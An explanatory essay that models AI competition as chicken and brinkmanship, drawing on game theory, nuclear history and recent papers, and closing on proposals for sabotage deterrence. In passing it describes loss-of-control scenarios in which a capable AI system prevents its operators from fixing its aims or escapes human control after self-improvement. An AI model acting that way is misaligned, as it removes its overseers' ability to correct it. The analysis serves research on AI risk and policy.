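# Chicken and brinkmanship as models of competition over dangerous AI

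## The game of chicken and how it differs from two other games

Chicken is a model of conflict in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what someone else chooses. The name comes from a dare in which two drivers head straight toward each other, each hoping the other will swerve. If only one swerves, that driver is called a chicken, slang for a coward, and the other is seen as a hero. If both swerve, neither loses much, but if neither does, the cars collide and both drivers may die.

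On its face, chicken fits two rivals competing to build advanced AI. The cars are AI programmes, the efforts of a company or a state to build ever more capable systems. Driving straight on, or *racing*, means pressing ahead with AI that could be dangerous. Swerving, or *yielding*, means slowing down or stopping. The crash is a catastrophe that strikes both sides, whoever caused it. The fit is disputed because two other games, the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, describe nearly the same situation and lead to quite different advice.

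People worry about two main kinds of crash. In the first, people lose control of the AI. Developers train modern AI systems on examples and feedback rather than writing out their behaviour rule by rule, and training can leave a system with aims that nobody intended. Operators can fix this fault in a weak system, but a system able to out-plan them might prevent the fix, and the harm would spread beyond the company or country that built it. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of test scenarios about AI risk, lists loss of control among the dangers of today's language models. The second kind of crash is a war, which a state might start if it expected a rival's AI to bring that rival a lasting military advantage. Experts disagree widely about how likely either crash is, but chicken requires only that both competitors rank the crash below every other outcome.

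### Four payoffs and three rankings

To make the picture exact, each side ranks the four ways the contest can end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) has the standard labels, which serve for any game of this shape:

- T, the "temptation", is a side's payoff for racing while the other yields.
- R, the "reward", is its payoff when both yield, which amounts to mutual restraint.
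- S, the "sucker" payoff, is what it gets for yielding while the other races.
- P, the "punishment", is its payoff when both race.

In chicken, the order from best to worst is T, R, S, P. A driver would most like to win, then to draw, then to lose, and would least like to crash.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a prosecutor offers the same deal to two suspects in separate cells. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confessed goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both serve a moderate sentence, and if both stay silent, both serve token sentences on a lesser charge. Confessing corresponds to racing. The order from best to worst is T, R, P, S, so the worst result is now being the only one to hold back.

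Of the three games, the stag hunt is the most favorable to cooperation. Hunters surround a stag, and all eat well if they all keep their places. A hunter who runs off after a passing rabbit gets a light meal and leaves the rest with nothing. If everyone chases rabbits, each has some chance of a light meal. The order is R, T, P, S, with mutual restraint first, so nobody wants to race if the others hold back. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) ranks the outcomes of arms races in the same order: mutual disarmament, being armed alone, an arms race, and being disarmed while others are armed.

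| Game | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | Racing alone (T) | Mutual restraint (R) | Yielding alone (S) | Mutual racing (P) |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Racing alone (T) | Mutual restraint (R) | Mutual racing (P) | Yielding alone (S) |
| Stag hunt | Mutual restraint (R) | Racing alone (T) | Mutual racing (P) | Yielding alone (S) |

Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma have the same top two outcomes, in the same order. They differ only in the order of the bottom two, which determines whether a side does better to yield or to race when its rival is going to race anyway. In chicken it does better to yield, because the crash is worse than losing, but in the prisoner's dilemma it does better to race, because being left behind alone is the worst outcome.

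A change in what a player expects to happen if both sides press on can be enough to turn a prisoner's dilemma into chicken. In one scenario that Cobben and colleagues use, a defence minister must choose between verifiable limits on autonomous strike drones and rapid deployment, while a rival state faces the same choice. Accepting limits alone is the minister's worst outcome, since the rival's drone swarms would then dominate the region. The minister prefers even an arms race, with its constant danger of misfires and miscalculation, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the minister then learns that two such fleets facing each other would very probably start a war that ruined both countries, domination by the rival may look like the lesser evil. The game would then be chicken, even though the minister's options and goals are the same.

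A real risk is seldom easy to match to one game. Cobben and colleagues had an AI model sort 1,612 entries from a public catalogue of AI risks into six standard games. The model judged that 604 of them involved a genuine contest or coordination problem between several parties, and it matched each of those to three of the six games on average. The researchers themselves associate the prisoner's dilemma with races for capability, the stag hunt with the adoption of safe practices, and chicken with brinkmanship, in which one side presses its rival by raising a shared risk of disaster. Whether competition over AI has the payoffs of any of these games depends on facts about AI, such as whether one side can remove the danger by yielding.

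It is also possible that none of the three games applies. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye 1985) asks when states cooperate with no authority above them, and identifies two conditions that all three games meet. Both sides prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing (R is above P), so they can gain from an agreement. Each also prefers racing alone to yielding alone (T is above S), so they will not get that gain automatically. If a side prefers mutual racing to mutual restraint, Oye calls the game Deadlock, and no agreement can help. A company that saw only profit and no serious danger in building AI quickly would have this preference. Oye repeats a warning from the political scientist Harrison Wagner that an observer who sees conflict should suspect Deadlock before asking why the parties failed to act on a common interest.

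### What each side does if it chooses well

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. It is the usual first guess at how players who understand a game will play it.

The prisoner's dilemma has one equilibrium, in which both sides race. Racing gives a player a higher payoff whether the rival yields (T > R) or races (P > S). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, players need to know only their own payoffs to see this. So both race and get P, although both would have preferred R.

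In chicken, a side's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. If the rival yields, the best reply is to race, and if the rival races, the best reply is to yield. The game therefore has two equilibria, and in each of them one side races and the other yields. The side that yields cannot gain by switching to racing, because both sides would then crash, which is worse for it than losing. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium because either side could gain by racing, and the crash is not one because either side could gain by yielding. Each side prefers the equilibrium in which the other yields, but the payoffs do not determine which of the two occurs.

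The stag hunt also has two equilibria, but in one both sides hold back and in the other both race. Both sides prefer the first, and only mistrust can keep them from reaching it. A side that thinks its rival will hold back with probability q does better to hold back too if q is greater than (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)]. The worse it is to be left behind than to be in a race, the more trust a side needs before restraint makes sense.

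### How often both sides race

Chicken also has a mixed equilibrium, in which the two sides can crash. If neither side can tell what the other will do, each may race with some probability. At equilibrium, each side's probability makes the other indifferent between racing and yielding, so neither has a reason to change.

Let T = 1, R = 0, S = −1 and P = −10, and let p be the probability that the rival races. A side that yields gets 0 if the rival yields and −1 if the rival races, for an average of −p. A side that races gets 1 if the rival yields and −10 if the rival races, for an average of 1 − 11p. The two averages are equal when p is one tenth. Each side therefore races one time in ten, so both race, and crash, one time in a hundred.

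Now let the crash be ten times worse, with P = −100. The average from racing falls to 1 − 101p, and it equals −p when p is one hundredth. Each side races one time in a hundred, and both race one time in ten thousand. For any payoffs in chicken's order the formula is

p = (T − R) / [(T − R) + (S − P)]

where T − R is what a side gains by racing against a rival who yields, and S − P is what it saves by yielding to a rival who races.

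A worse crash makes crashes rarer. Suppose the loss from a crash rises from 10 to 100 and both sides still race one time in ten. Racing is now a terrible bet, because a one-in-ten chance of losing 100 far outweighs a nine-in-ten chance of winning 1. Both sides therefore race less often, which makes racing safer, until the prize is again just worth the risk. Since the prize has not grown, the chance of meeting a racing rival must fall about as fast as the loss from a crash has risen. A crash requires both sides to race, so its probability falls with the square of that change, and a crash that is ten times worse happens a hundred times less often. On these numbers, both sides are better off with the deadlier crash, since their average payoff improves from −0.1 to −0.01.

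In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a worse P doesn't change either side's choice. Both sides always race as long as P is higher than S. If P drops below S, the game becomes chicken.

The comforting result depends on both sides knowing how bad a crash would be. If the true payoff is −100 and both believe it is −10, they race one time in ten, crash one time in a hundred, and average −1 each, which is a hundred times the loss they would suffer if they knew the truth. The mixed equilibrium is also awkward as a description of real people, because each side's probability of racing is set to keep the other side indifferent and so depends on the *other* side's payoffs. If one government puts the crash at −100 and its rival puts it at −10, and each knows the other's view, the more frightened government races one time in ten and the less frightened one time in a hundred. Hardly anyone would predict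 that of actual governments. It seems wiser to use the mixed equilibrium to see how the danger changes with the stakes than to predict what each side will do.

Two rivals would each do better by agreeing to follow a coin toss than by guessing what the other will do. The coin decides which side races and which yields. The side told to yield has no reason to disobey, since it expects the other to race, so they avoid the crash. With the numbers above, each side averages 0. But it is hard to find a coin that both sides would trust when the prize is a lead in AI.

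### Reassurance and repetition

A promise to yield can be dangerous in chicken because the best reply is the opposite of what the rival does. A driver who hears that the other car will swerve has a reason to keep going, and if both drivers hear this and keep going, they crash. In the stag hunt, a hunter who hears that the others will stay has a reason to stay too.

Cobben and colleagues found this effect in AI models. They put 15 language models through 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, with each model playing both sides. Both sides cooperated in 77% of the chicken scenarios and 47% of the prisoner's dilemmas. The gap was much wider for some models. DeepSeek V3.2 reached the best joint result in 87% of the chicken scenarios and 8% of the prisoner's dilemmas. The researchers attribute the difference to the deterrent effect of catastrophe, which is consistent with the ranking of payoffs. They then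 let six of the models exchange messages or make binding contracts. Both measures backfired in chicken. Models that expected the other party to swerve often drove straight on, and the share of scenarios that ended in a crash rose from 6% to 26% with messages and to 38% with contracts.

A language model reading a short story is a poor stand-in for a company's board or a country's cabinet. The models' behaviour was also fragile, since on average they cooperated less in these two games once the researchers added the payoffs as numbers. Still, the results are in the direction that the best replies in chicken imply, and they are a reason to doubt that more talk between rivals necessarily makes them safer.

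Repeated play also affects chicken differently from the other two games. In the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, Oye argues, a side that races today makes its rival less willing to cooperate tomorrow, so the expectation of meeting again favours restraint. In chicken, that expectation may instead encourage a driver to hold course today to make the other swerve next time, since a reputation for never yielding becomes worth some risk to acquire. Oye adds that a credible policy of responding in kind can offset this, because both drivers then expect that holding course now will bring more collisions later.

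All of this assumes that the game will be played again with similar payoffs. Oye thinks the payoffs often change, as when a surprise attack alters what either side can do afterwards. AI companies that release one model after another may be in a repeated contest for now, but a crash that ended human control would leave no later round in which anyone could benefit from a reputation for toughness.

### Origins of the game

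Bertrand Russell brought the dare into political argument in 1959, when he compared it in *Common sense and nuclear warfare* with the nuclear policy of the governments of East and West, which the American Secretary of State John Foster Dulles called brinkmanship. Russell had heard that the sport was popular with "youthful degenerates". He complained that people think it wicked when boys risk only their own lives, yet each side admires its own statesmen for risking the lives of hundreds of millions. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966), worked out how threats and commitments operate between rivals who fear the same disaster. Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah devoted a paper to the game, *The Game of Chicken* (1966). Glenn Snyder then compared it with the prisoner's dilemma as a model of international politics. His paper began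 as the first working paper of *The Deterrence Project*, a research programme that produced thirteen in-depth studies of international crises, and appeared in *International Studies Quarterly* in 1971.

Biologists arrived at the same game by studying fights between animals of the same species. These fights, over mates or territory, often stop short of serious injury, and a common explanation was that restraint is good for the species. *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (Maynard Smith and Price, 1973) used game theory and computer simulations to show that it also benefits the individual animal.

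In the simplest version, known as hawk-dove, two animals contest a prize worth V. A hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt, and an injury reduces its payoff by C. A dove makes a display and retreats if attacked. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets V and the dove gets nothing. Two doves average V/2 each, and two hawks average (V − C)/2 each. If C is greater than V, two hawks do worse on average than a dove that retreats, and the payoffs are ranked as in chicken. If C is less than V, the two lowest payoffs switch places and the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

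The mixed equilibrium is more plausible among animals than among governments, because no animal has to randomise. Some can be hawks for life and others doves. The London Review of Books' *Evolution and Theory of Games* gives the rule for the proportions: hawks and doves must do equally well, or whichever did better would spread. They do equally well when hawks make up V/C of the population, where V is the value of the prize and C is the harm from an injury. If V is 1 and C is 10, one animal in ten is a hawk, and one meeting in a hundred is between two hawks.

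## The case for chicken: competing by raising a shared risk

One reason to describe competition over AI as chicken is that the competitors themselves say they fear a crash. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," said Hassabis. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but thought an enforceable deal would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which presents an economic model of competition under a shared risk of disaster, opens with this exchange. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, collects similar statements. Amodei and Elon Musk have each put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has said it is "not zero".

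Suppose two companies believe this. If one slowed down, the other would have the market to itself, and perhaps a lasting lead. Each would still rather slow down alone than see people lose control of AI. But neither has to slow down today, because the danger in any one week is small and the other company, which is also frightened, may give way first. So both carry on, and the danger grows although neither wants it to.

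The prisoner's dilemma explains the same behaviour by assuming that each company prefers a dangerous mutual race to being left behind. That is hard to believe if the race ends in a catastrophe that would kill the company's own founders and staff. It is easier to believe if a second racer adds little to the danger, so much of the dispute over which model fits is about how much danger a second racer adds.

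Few people have argued in print that the AI race is a game of chicken. *AGI的胆小者游戏* ("AGI's game of chicken", 2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), is one of the few pieces that make this argument. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. The commentator pictures China and the United States accelerating toward each other on a single-lane road where only the bravest can win, and advises Chinese developers to weld the accelerator down. Most of the piece is about investment, though. The commentator suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development to find a dignified way out of spending they could not sustain.

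*A Theory of International AI Coordination* (2018), a student essay from the *Yale Review of International Studies*, applies chicken to a moment when two states have each built but not yet released a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability at nearly all mental tasks. Neither state knows whether its AI will do good or harm. The essay treats such moments as rare, because this kind of game is over in an instant, while developers of a technology have continual chances to coordinate.

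Other writers come close to the chicken model without using it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that competitors may risk extinction rather than accept defeat, and compares this to the nuclear arms race. Fortune's *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (2026) refers in its headline to a different game, in which nobody can escape the danger by making someone else swerve. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* sorts the race into prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts and leaves out chicken.

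The companies' behaviour isn't clear evidence for chicken either. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on a Saturday in September, but a driver who hopes to win at chicken doesn't usually announce a wish to slow down. The answers at Davos fit all three games, because in each of them both sides prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race.

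The best reply to the 2018 essay is that two rivals in a game of chicken can approach disaster slowly, with many chances to yield. This is called brinkmanship, and it has its own theory.

### A threat that leaves something to chance

The idea of brinkmanship starts from the puzzle of how nuclear weapons could help a state get its way. If two states can each destroy the other even after being attacked, a state that starts a nuclear war destroys itself, so a threat to start one over some lesser dispute is hard to believe.

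Schelling devoted a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* to "the threat that leaves something to chance". *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), a study of nuclear threats, retells his example of two mountain climbers on one rope. One climber wants something from the other and threatens to jump. The other has no reason to believe the threat, because both would die. But the first climber can move closer to the edge, or take one foot off the rock. Anyone can see this move, and it isn't suicide, but it makes a fall more likely, and the rope makes both climbers share that risk. The second climber may give in just to get the first away from the edge.

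A side that could never credibly threaten to cause a disaster can still credibly run a risk of one. It only has to stay a little longer in a situation where one might happen, without ever choosing the disaster itself, and its rival has to decide whether to stay too. Schelling called this a "competition in risk taking", a test of nerve more than of force.

The political scientist Robert Powell developed the idea in formal models in 1988 and 1990. In a contest of this kind each side has some level of *resolve*, the greatest risk of disaster it would bear before yielding. One can work out a simple version from the payoffs of chicken. Suppose a side can yield and get S, or take a single gamble that brings the crash (P) with probability r and victory (T) otherwise. It is indifferent when (1 − r)T + rP = S, which gives

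r = (T − S) / (T − P)

With T = 1, S = −1 and P = −10, r is 2/11, so this side would accept a risk of up to about 18% to win. If the crash is ten times worse, with P = −100, it would accept only about 2%. Powell's models are harder because neither side knows the other's resolve, and each has to infer it from how long the other has held out.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that government officials might come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. An official with the payoffs above would run an 18% risk of the crash to win, despite ranking the crash far below every other outcome. Tolerating such a risk therefore doesn't imply that officials prefer the crash to losing, as they would in a prisoner's dilemma.

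### The Cuban missile crisis

The standard example of brinkmanship is the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, when the United States found Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, blockaded the island and demanded their removal. According to Foreign Affairs' *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 50*, President Kennedy thought the chance of escalation to war was "between 1 in 3 and even". That figure is less certain than its fame suggests, because the Harvard Gazette (2007) attributes the same odds to historians judging in hindsight. The Gazette also gives an estimate of 100 million deaths.

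If Kennedy held his course while believing that this put the risk of war at one in three, the formula above implies that, in his view, the gap between winning and backing down was at least half as large as the gap between backing down and war. He may have valued winning that much. He may also have thought that backing down would not make the country safe, and so would remove less of the risk than the formula assumes.

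It later emerged that the Soviet Union had also sent about 100 tactical nuclear weapons to Cuba, and that the local commander could have launched them without further codes or orders from Moscow. Washington had scheduled an air strike and invasion for the third week of the crisis, and according to Foreign Affairs, these would probably have set off a nuclear response. Neither leader fully controlled this risk, as Schelling's theory requires. But a threat works only through the danger that the other side perceives, and much of the danger put no pressure on Washington because Washington did not know about it.

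Political scientists also disagree about how often brinkmanship works. Schwartz and Horowitz describe one camp that believes nuclear threats can win concessions and another that doubts it. Among the doubters, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found little evidence in the historical record that nuclear weapons are useful for anything beyond self-defence. Most scholars accept that deterring a rival from acting is easier than compelling it to change course, since a rival that changes course has visibly given in. Getting a competitor to slow down an AI programme that is already running would therefore be harder than deterring it from starting one.

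### Steps toward the edge in AI

Brinkmanship describes AI competition only if competitors can gradually raise the risk of a shared disaster. A company could do this by spending less time testing a system before release. It could also hand more of its research to AI systems, so that progress speeds up and fewer people check each step, or weaken the safeguards that limit what its systems may do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that a race would leave less time for work on keeping AI under control and less money for safety research, and would lead programmers to loosen restraints to keep up.

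Like the climbers, the competitors do not know where the edge is. Fudenberg and Koh describe the risk in their model as if disaster strikes when the technology crosses a threshold that nobody can see. Their starkest example is an AI that can rapidly improve itself and escapes human control. Any advance might cross the threshold, although most will turn out to be harmless.

AI competition differs from the climbing example in two ways, however. A climber who takes a foot off the rock gains only by frightening the other climber, while a company that shortens its testing releases its product sooner and would benefit even if its rivals never noticed. Most of the risk in AI also seems to be a by-product of trying to get ahead, not an attempt to frighten anyone. The model can still apply, because a rival that sees the danger growing has the same reason to yield whatever the motive behind it.

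But raising the risk only puts pressure on a rival who can see it. Other companies can see a laboratory move its release date forward, but they will find it much harder to learn that the laboratory has cut its internal testing from eight weeks to three, or that its AI systems now approve one another's work. These hidden risks make a crash more likely without pressing anyone to yield, as the tactical weapons in Cuba did.

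People may also respond to a rival's risk-taking by copying it. In an experiment with a simplified AI race, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that once one competitor acted unsafely, the other became more likely to do so too. This result counts against single-round chicken as a model, because the best reply to racing in that game is to yield. It is less of a problem for brinkmanship, where the sides are expected to match each other's steps until one backs down.

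How a contest ends determines which player sets the level of danger. *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025) models players who choose how tightly to restrict a risky technology before they compete with it. Tighter restrictions make a catastrophe less likely but leave the technology less powerful. In the equilibria where nobody randomises, all players choose the same level of restriction, and the preferences of the most reckless player determine which levels can last. In brinkmanship, the less determined player sets the level of danger instead, because the contest ends as soon as that player gives up.

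### How far each side will go

Sorokin and Winter (2026), in *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, turn Schelling's idea into a model with which one can calculate the chance of disaster. They have conflicts between states in mind and do not discuss AI. Two sides face each other, and there are three possible payoffs:

- A side that yields first gets 1, the safe payoff.
- The side that outlasts it gets 1 + θ, where θ (theta) is that side's prize for winning.
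- If disaster comes before either yields, both get 0.

In the notation of chicken, T is 1 + θ, S is 1 and P is 0. The model has no R, because the contest ends either with a winner and a loser or in disaster.

Each side knows what it expects to gain by winning, but not what winning is worth to its rival. The two values are independent draws from the same distribution. As the confrontation escalates, disaster strikes if it reaches a threshold that is set at random and hidden from both sides. Each side chooses only how far to escalate before it yields.

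A side that is about to yield must decide whether to hold on a moment longer. If the rival yields in that moment, the side gains θ. If disaster strikes instead, it loses the safe payoff of 1 it could have had. It should hold on as long as θ times the chance that the rival yields is greater than the chance of disaster, and yield once the two are equal.

The rival is following the same reasoning, so the two rules have to fit together. Sorokin and Winter state the result in terms of accumulated hazard, H, which adds up the small risks run on the way up the scale. The chance of having escaped disaster so far is e^(−H). A side with prize x yields when the accumulated hazard reaches

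H(x) = ∫ z · f(z) / (1 − F(z)) dz, from the lowest possible prize up to x

Here F(z) is the probability that a prize is below z, and f(z) is the density at z. The fraction f(z) / (1 − F(z)) measures how fast rivals with prizes near z drop out, as a share of those still in the game. The game also has lopsided equilibria, in which one side tends to give way because both expect it to. Sorokin and Winter exclude these by assuming a small chance that either side will never yield, then letting that chance shrink to zero.

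Suppose that prizes are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Then F(z) = z, the fraction is 1/(1 − z), and H(x) = −x − ln(1 − x). The chance that no disaster happens before a side with prize x yields is (1 − x)e^x. The table, which is the author's own calculation, compares the total risk that such a side will bear with the largest single gamble it would take to win outright, as given by the formula for r.

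| Prize for winning | Total risk borne before yielding | Largest single gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 33% |
| 0.8 | 55% | 44% |
| 0.9 | 75% | 47% |

A side with little to gain gives up almost at once. A side with a prize of 0.9 would refuse any single gamble with more than a 47% chance of disaster, but if its rival keeps going, it will stay through risks that add up to 75%. This happens because it takes the risk a little at a time. At each point, the danger it has already survived no longer affects its decision, and the next small risk looks worth taking because the rival might be about to yield. This seems to be the most worrying feature of drawn-out chicken, and a plausible one for AI companies that decide about one model at a time.

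Most contests end much sooner, because the side with the smaller prize yields first. To find the overall chance of peace, meaning that someone yields before disaster, one averages the chance of escape over the smaller of the two prizes. Call it u. The smaller of two draws spread evenly from 0 to 1 has density 2(1 − u), so

chance of peace = 2 ∫ (1 − u) · (1 − u)e^u du, from 0 to 1, = 4e − 10 ≈ 0.873

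Disaster therefore comes about 12.7% of the time. If the prizes are spread from 0 to 2, every side accepts twice the hazard at the same rank in the distribution. The chance of escape at rank u becomes (1 − u)²e^(2u), and

chance of peace = 2 ∫ (1 − u)³e^(2u) du, from 0 to 1, = (3e² − 19)/4 ≈ 0.792

Disaster now happens about 20.8% of the time. The author calculated these integrals too, and they agree with the chances of peace that Sorokin and Winter published.

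If every possible prize has the same value θ, Sorokin and Winter's formula gives a chance of peace in brinkmanship of 2/(2 + θ). With the earlier payoffs of T = 1, S = −1 and P = −10, winning is worth 2 more than yielding, and yielding is worth 9 more than the crash, so θ is 2/9 and disaster comes 10% of the time. In the single round of chicken, with R = 0, the mixed equilibrium had a crash only 1% of the time. If P falls to −100, the risk drops to 1% in brinkmanship and to 0.01% in the single round. A worse crash still makes both sides more careful, but it reduces the risk much less when they can approach the crash gradually.

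### Larger prizes, better information and riskier steps

A larger prize can leave both sides worse off. Sorokin and Winter compare the even spread of prizes from 0 to 1 with a distribution over the same range in which high prizes are more common, which raises the average prize from 1/2 to 2/3. The chance of peace falls from 0.873 to about 0.806, and each side's average payoff falls from about 1.155 to 1.120. The winner gets more on average, but both sides hold out longer, and the added losses from disaster exceed the gain from the larger prize. If the same holds for AI, all the competitors could end up worse off after learning that advanced systems will be worth more than anyone thought.

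Sorokin and Winter's main result is that disaster becomes less likely when both sides get a more accurate idea of what winning would be worth to them, provided neither becomes more optimistic on average. The table gives their figures for the chance of peace when the true prizes are spread evenly from 0 to some maximum.

| Largest possible prize | Sides know only the average | Sides know their own prize |
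|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.873 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.792 |
| 10 | 0.286 | 0.533 |

When each side knows only the average value of the prize, both have equal reason to hold on. Once each learns what its own prize is worth, one of them usually finds that it has less to gain than it thought and gives up earlier. The other may hold on longer, but this does less harm because the contest ends as soon as one side yields. Both sides also have higher payoffs on average. Neither has to tell its rival anything, so the result is separate from the usual argument for transparency between enemies.

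In AI, a company might learn how long a lead over its competitors lasts, or a government might study whether being first would bring a lasting military advantage or one of only a few months. Under the model, such studies are worthwhile even if some show that the prize is enormous.

If the two sides start out alike and only one of them learns slightly more, peace becomes more likely, by half as much as if both had learned. The exception is when the sides start out unequal, because the same improvement can then make peace less likely. In one of Sorokin and Winter's examples, one side knows its prize exactly while the other's estimates all lie close to the average. Peace is almost certain because the poorly informed side nearly always gives way at once. If that side gets slightly better information, the chance of peace falls. The leading AI companies are unequal, and so are the United States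 and China, so the exception may matter more for AI than the rule.

Making each step of escalation safer may not reduce the total risk. The economist Barry Nalebuff showed in 1986 that in a continuous model of brinkmanship, the expected damage does not depend on how quickly risk rises with escalation. Sorokin and Winter find the same for the chance of peace. Both sides stop sooner when each step is more dangerous and go further when it is less dangerous. They bear the same total risk because their prizes determine how much they will accept. Suppose a new safety technique halved the danger of releasing an AI system after a short test. Two rivals in this model would cut their tests or other precautions until the danger returned to its previous level.

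This is consistent with the finding that a worse crash makes both sides more careful, because severity affects what a side stands to lose, while Nalebuff's result concerns only how fast the probability of a crash rises. Sorokin and Winter also allow that measures such as hotlines and better early warning may help in ways outside the model, such as by making a disaster less destructive.

A more serious problem for AI is that the result requires both sides to know how hazardous each step is. Suppose that prizes run from 0 to 1 and both sides think each step is half as dangerous as it really is. They climb until they believe they have run their usual risk, but they have actually accumulated twice the hazard. By the author's calculation, the chance of disaster rises from 12.7% to 20.8%, the same as if the prizes had doubled. Experts disagree about the risk from AI by far more than a factor of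 two. Research that measures the danger correctly could therefore help even where reducing the danger would not, if the competitors had been too optimistic and believed the measurements.

### How well the model fits AI

In the model the two prizes are independent, so a side that learns about its own prize learns nothing about its rival's. This fits some of what AI competitors want. One company may need a breakthrough to survive, for example, while another has a profitable business to fall back on. But much of the prize is common to both sides. Superintelligence might give decisive military power to whichever state built it first, and a test that made this look more likely would make both states more stubborn. Sorokin and Winter regard the independence of the prizes as their most important restriction and make no claim about cases where the prizes are linked in this way, so their favourable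 result about information might not hold for AI.

The model also has exactly two sides, so the contest ends when one yields, whereas if one of six companies yields, the other five may carry on. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 count of 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, some of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. The model also leaves out that real competitors can negotiate limits, try to make it impossible for themselves to yield, or pretend to be less afraid than they are.

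The most important assumption in chicken is that a side that yields takes both itself and its rival out of danger. This is true of the climbers, and of two drivers on a wide road, but an AI company that stops does not stop its competitor. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts the race to AGI with nuclear deterrence. When both states could retaliate after a nuclear attack, a state that waited preserved the peace. In the paper's model of the AGI race, a player that waits has no effect on the chance of catastrophe. If that is right, refusing to yield adds nothing to the danger, and a side that wants the prize has no reason to yield, however much it fears catastrophe.

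In an intermediate case, the winner's AI brings a 20% chance of disaster to both sides even after the loser has yielded. This reduces the expected value of winning and of yielding in the same proportion, so both sides keep the same rule and hold out for as long as before. The total chance of disaster rises from 12.7% to about 30%, again by the author's calculation. Chicken can still describe how such a contest unfolds, but yielding removes only the danger that the contest creates. The model fits AI best if most of the danger comes from haste and a winner with nobody close behind would take the time to be careful.

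Fudenberg and Koh give one reason an exit might work even when the danger comes from the technology itself. In their model, the risk depends only on the firm that is ahead. If one firm stops when the risk is already high enough, the other prefers to stop as soon as it finds out, because further profits are no longer worth the danger. Each firm would still rather stop second, since it can advance a little further before it learns that the other has stopped. If firms learn of each other's exits slowly enough to make this worthwhile, but not so slowly that stopping first is pointless, they wait for each other much as Sorokin and Winter's rivals do.

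Leaving the race is a more plausible way to avoid the crash when the crash is a war over AI. If one state stopped building, its rival would no longer have a reason to attack it, and both would be safe from that war.

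## Threats to sabotage a rival's AI project

In a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the equivalent of the crash in Chicken is war between states. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that rivals would sabotage any state that came close to building superintelligence alone, and that this prospect could deter states from trying. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which neither side dares attack because the other could still destroy it in return.

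### How sabotage could deter a race

A state that builds superintelligence may be able to disarm or dominate every other state if it keeps control of the AI, but if it loses control, the AI threatens everyone. A state that is behind has reason to fear both outcomes, so Hendrycks and colleagues expect it to act before its rival finishes.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives two reasons why a promise to use the AI peacefully would be hard to believe. A penalty for breaking the promise may look heavy today but do little to deter a state that has become overwhelmingly powerful, and the leaders who made the promise may leave office or change their minds. Patell and Guest still think partial reassurance could prevent a war. A rival that already doubts whether superintelligence would be decisive, or whether its owner would attack, needs less persuading.

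The proposed trigger for sabotage is an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems carry out AI research without people and design their own successors. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, calls this the most plausible path to dominance, because a lead of a few months could suddenly become enormous. People could also plausibly lose control of the AI systems, because they would be checking very little of the work.

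To notice a recursion in time, a rival would have to watch data centres, chips, computing power and leading researchers. Hendrycks and Khoja think this is feasible for now. Data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that they are hard to build underground, so they are also easy targets. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

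Sabotage could start small. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), lists what China might do to an American project, from the mildest action to the most severe:

- cyberattacks on training runs and data centres
- covert damage to cables, power connections or buildings
- frequent assassinations of leading researchers
- conventional missile strikes on data centres and the power grid
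- tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure
- nuclear explosions high above the United States, which would wreck electronics across the country

Delaney thinks China is much less likely to take the later steps than the early ones. The early steps fit Schelling's idea of a threat that leaves something to chance, since a cyberattack falls short of war but makes it more likely.

### Prevention compared with nuclear retaliation

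Under MAD, a state threatens to retaliate after a nuclear attack, so both sides may keep their weapons and neither has to act unless the other fires. Under MAIM, a state threatens to strike first, while its rival is still training an AI at home. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research institute RAND, objects that this reverses the logic of MAD, because peace in the Cold War depended on neither side being able to win by striking first, and MAIM would make striking first a policy.

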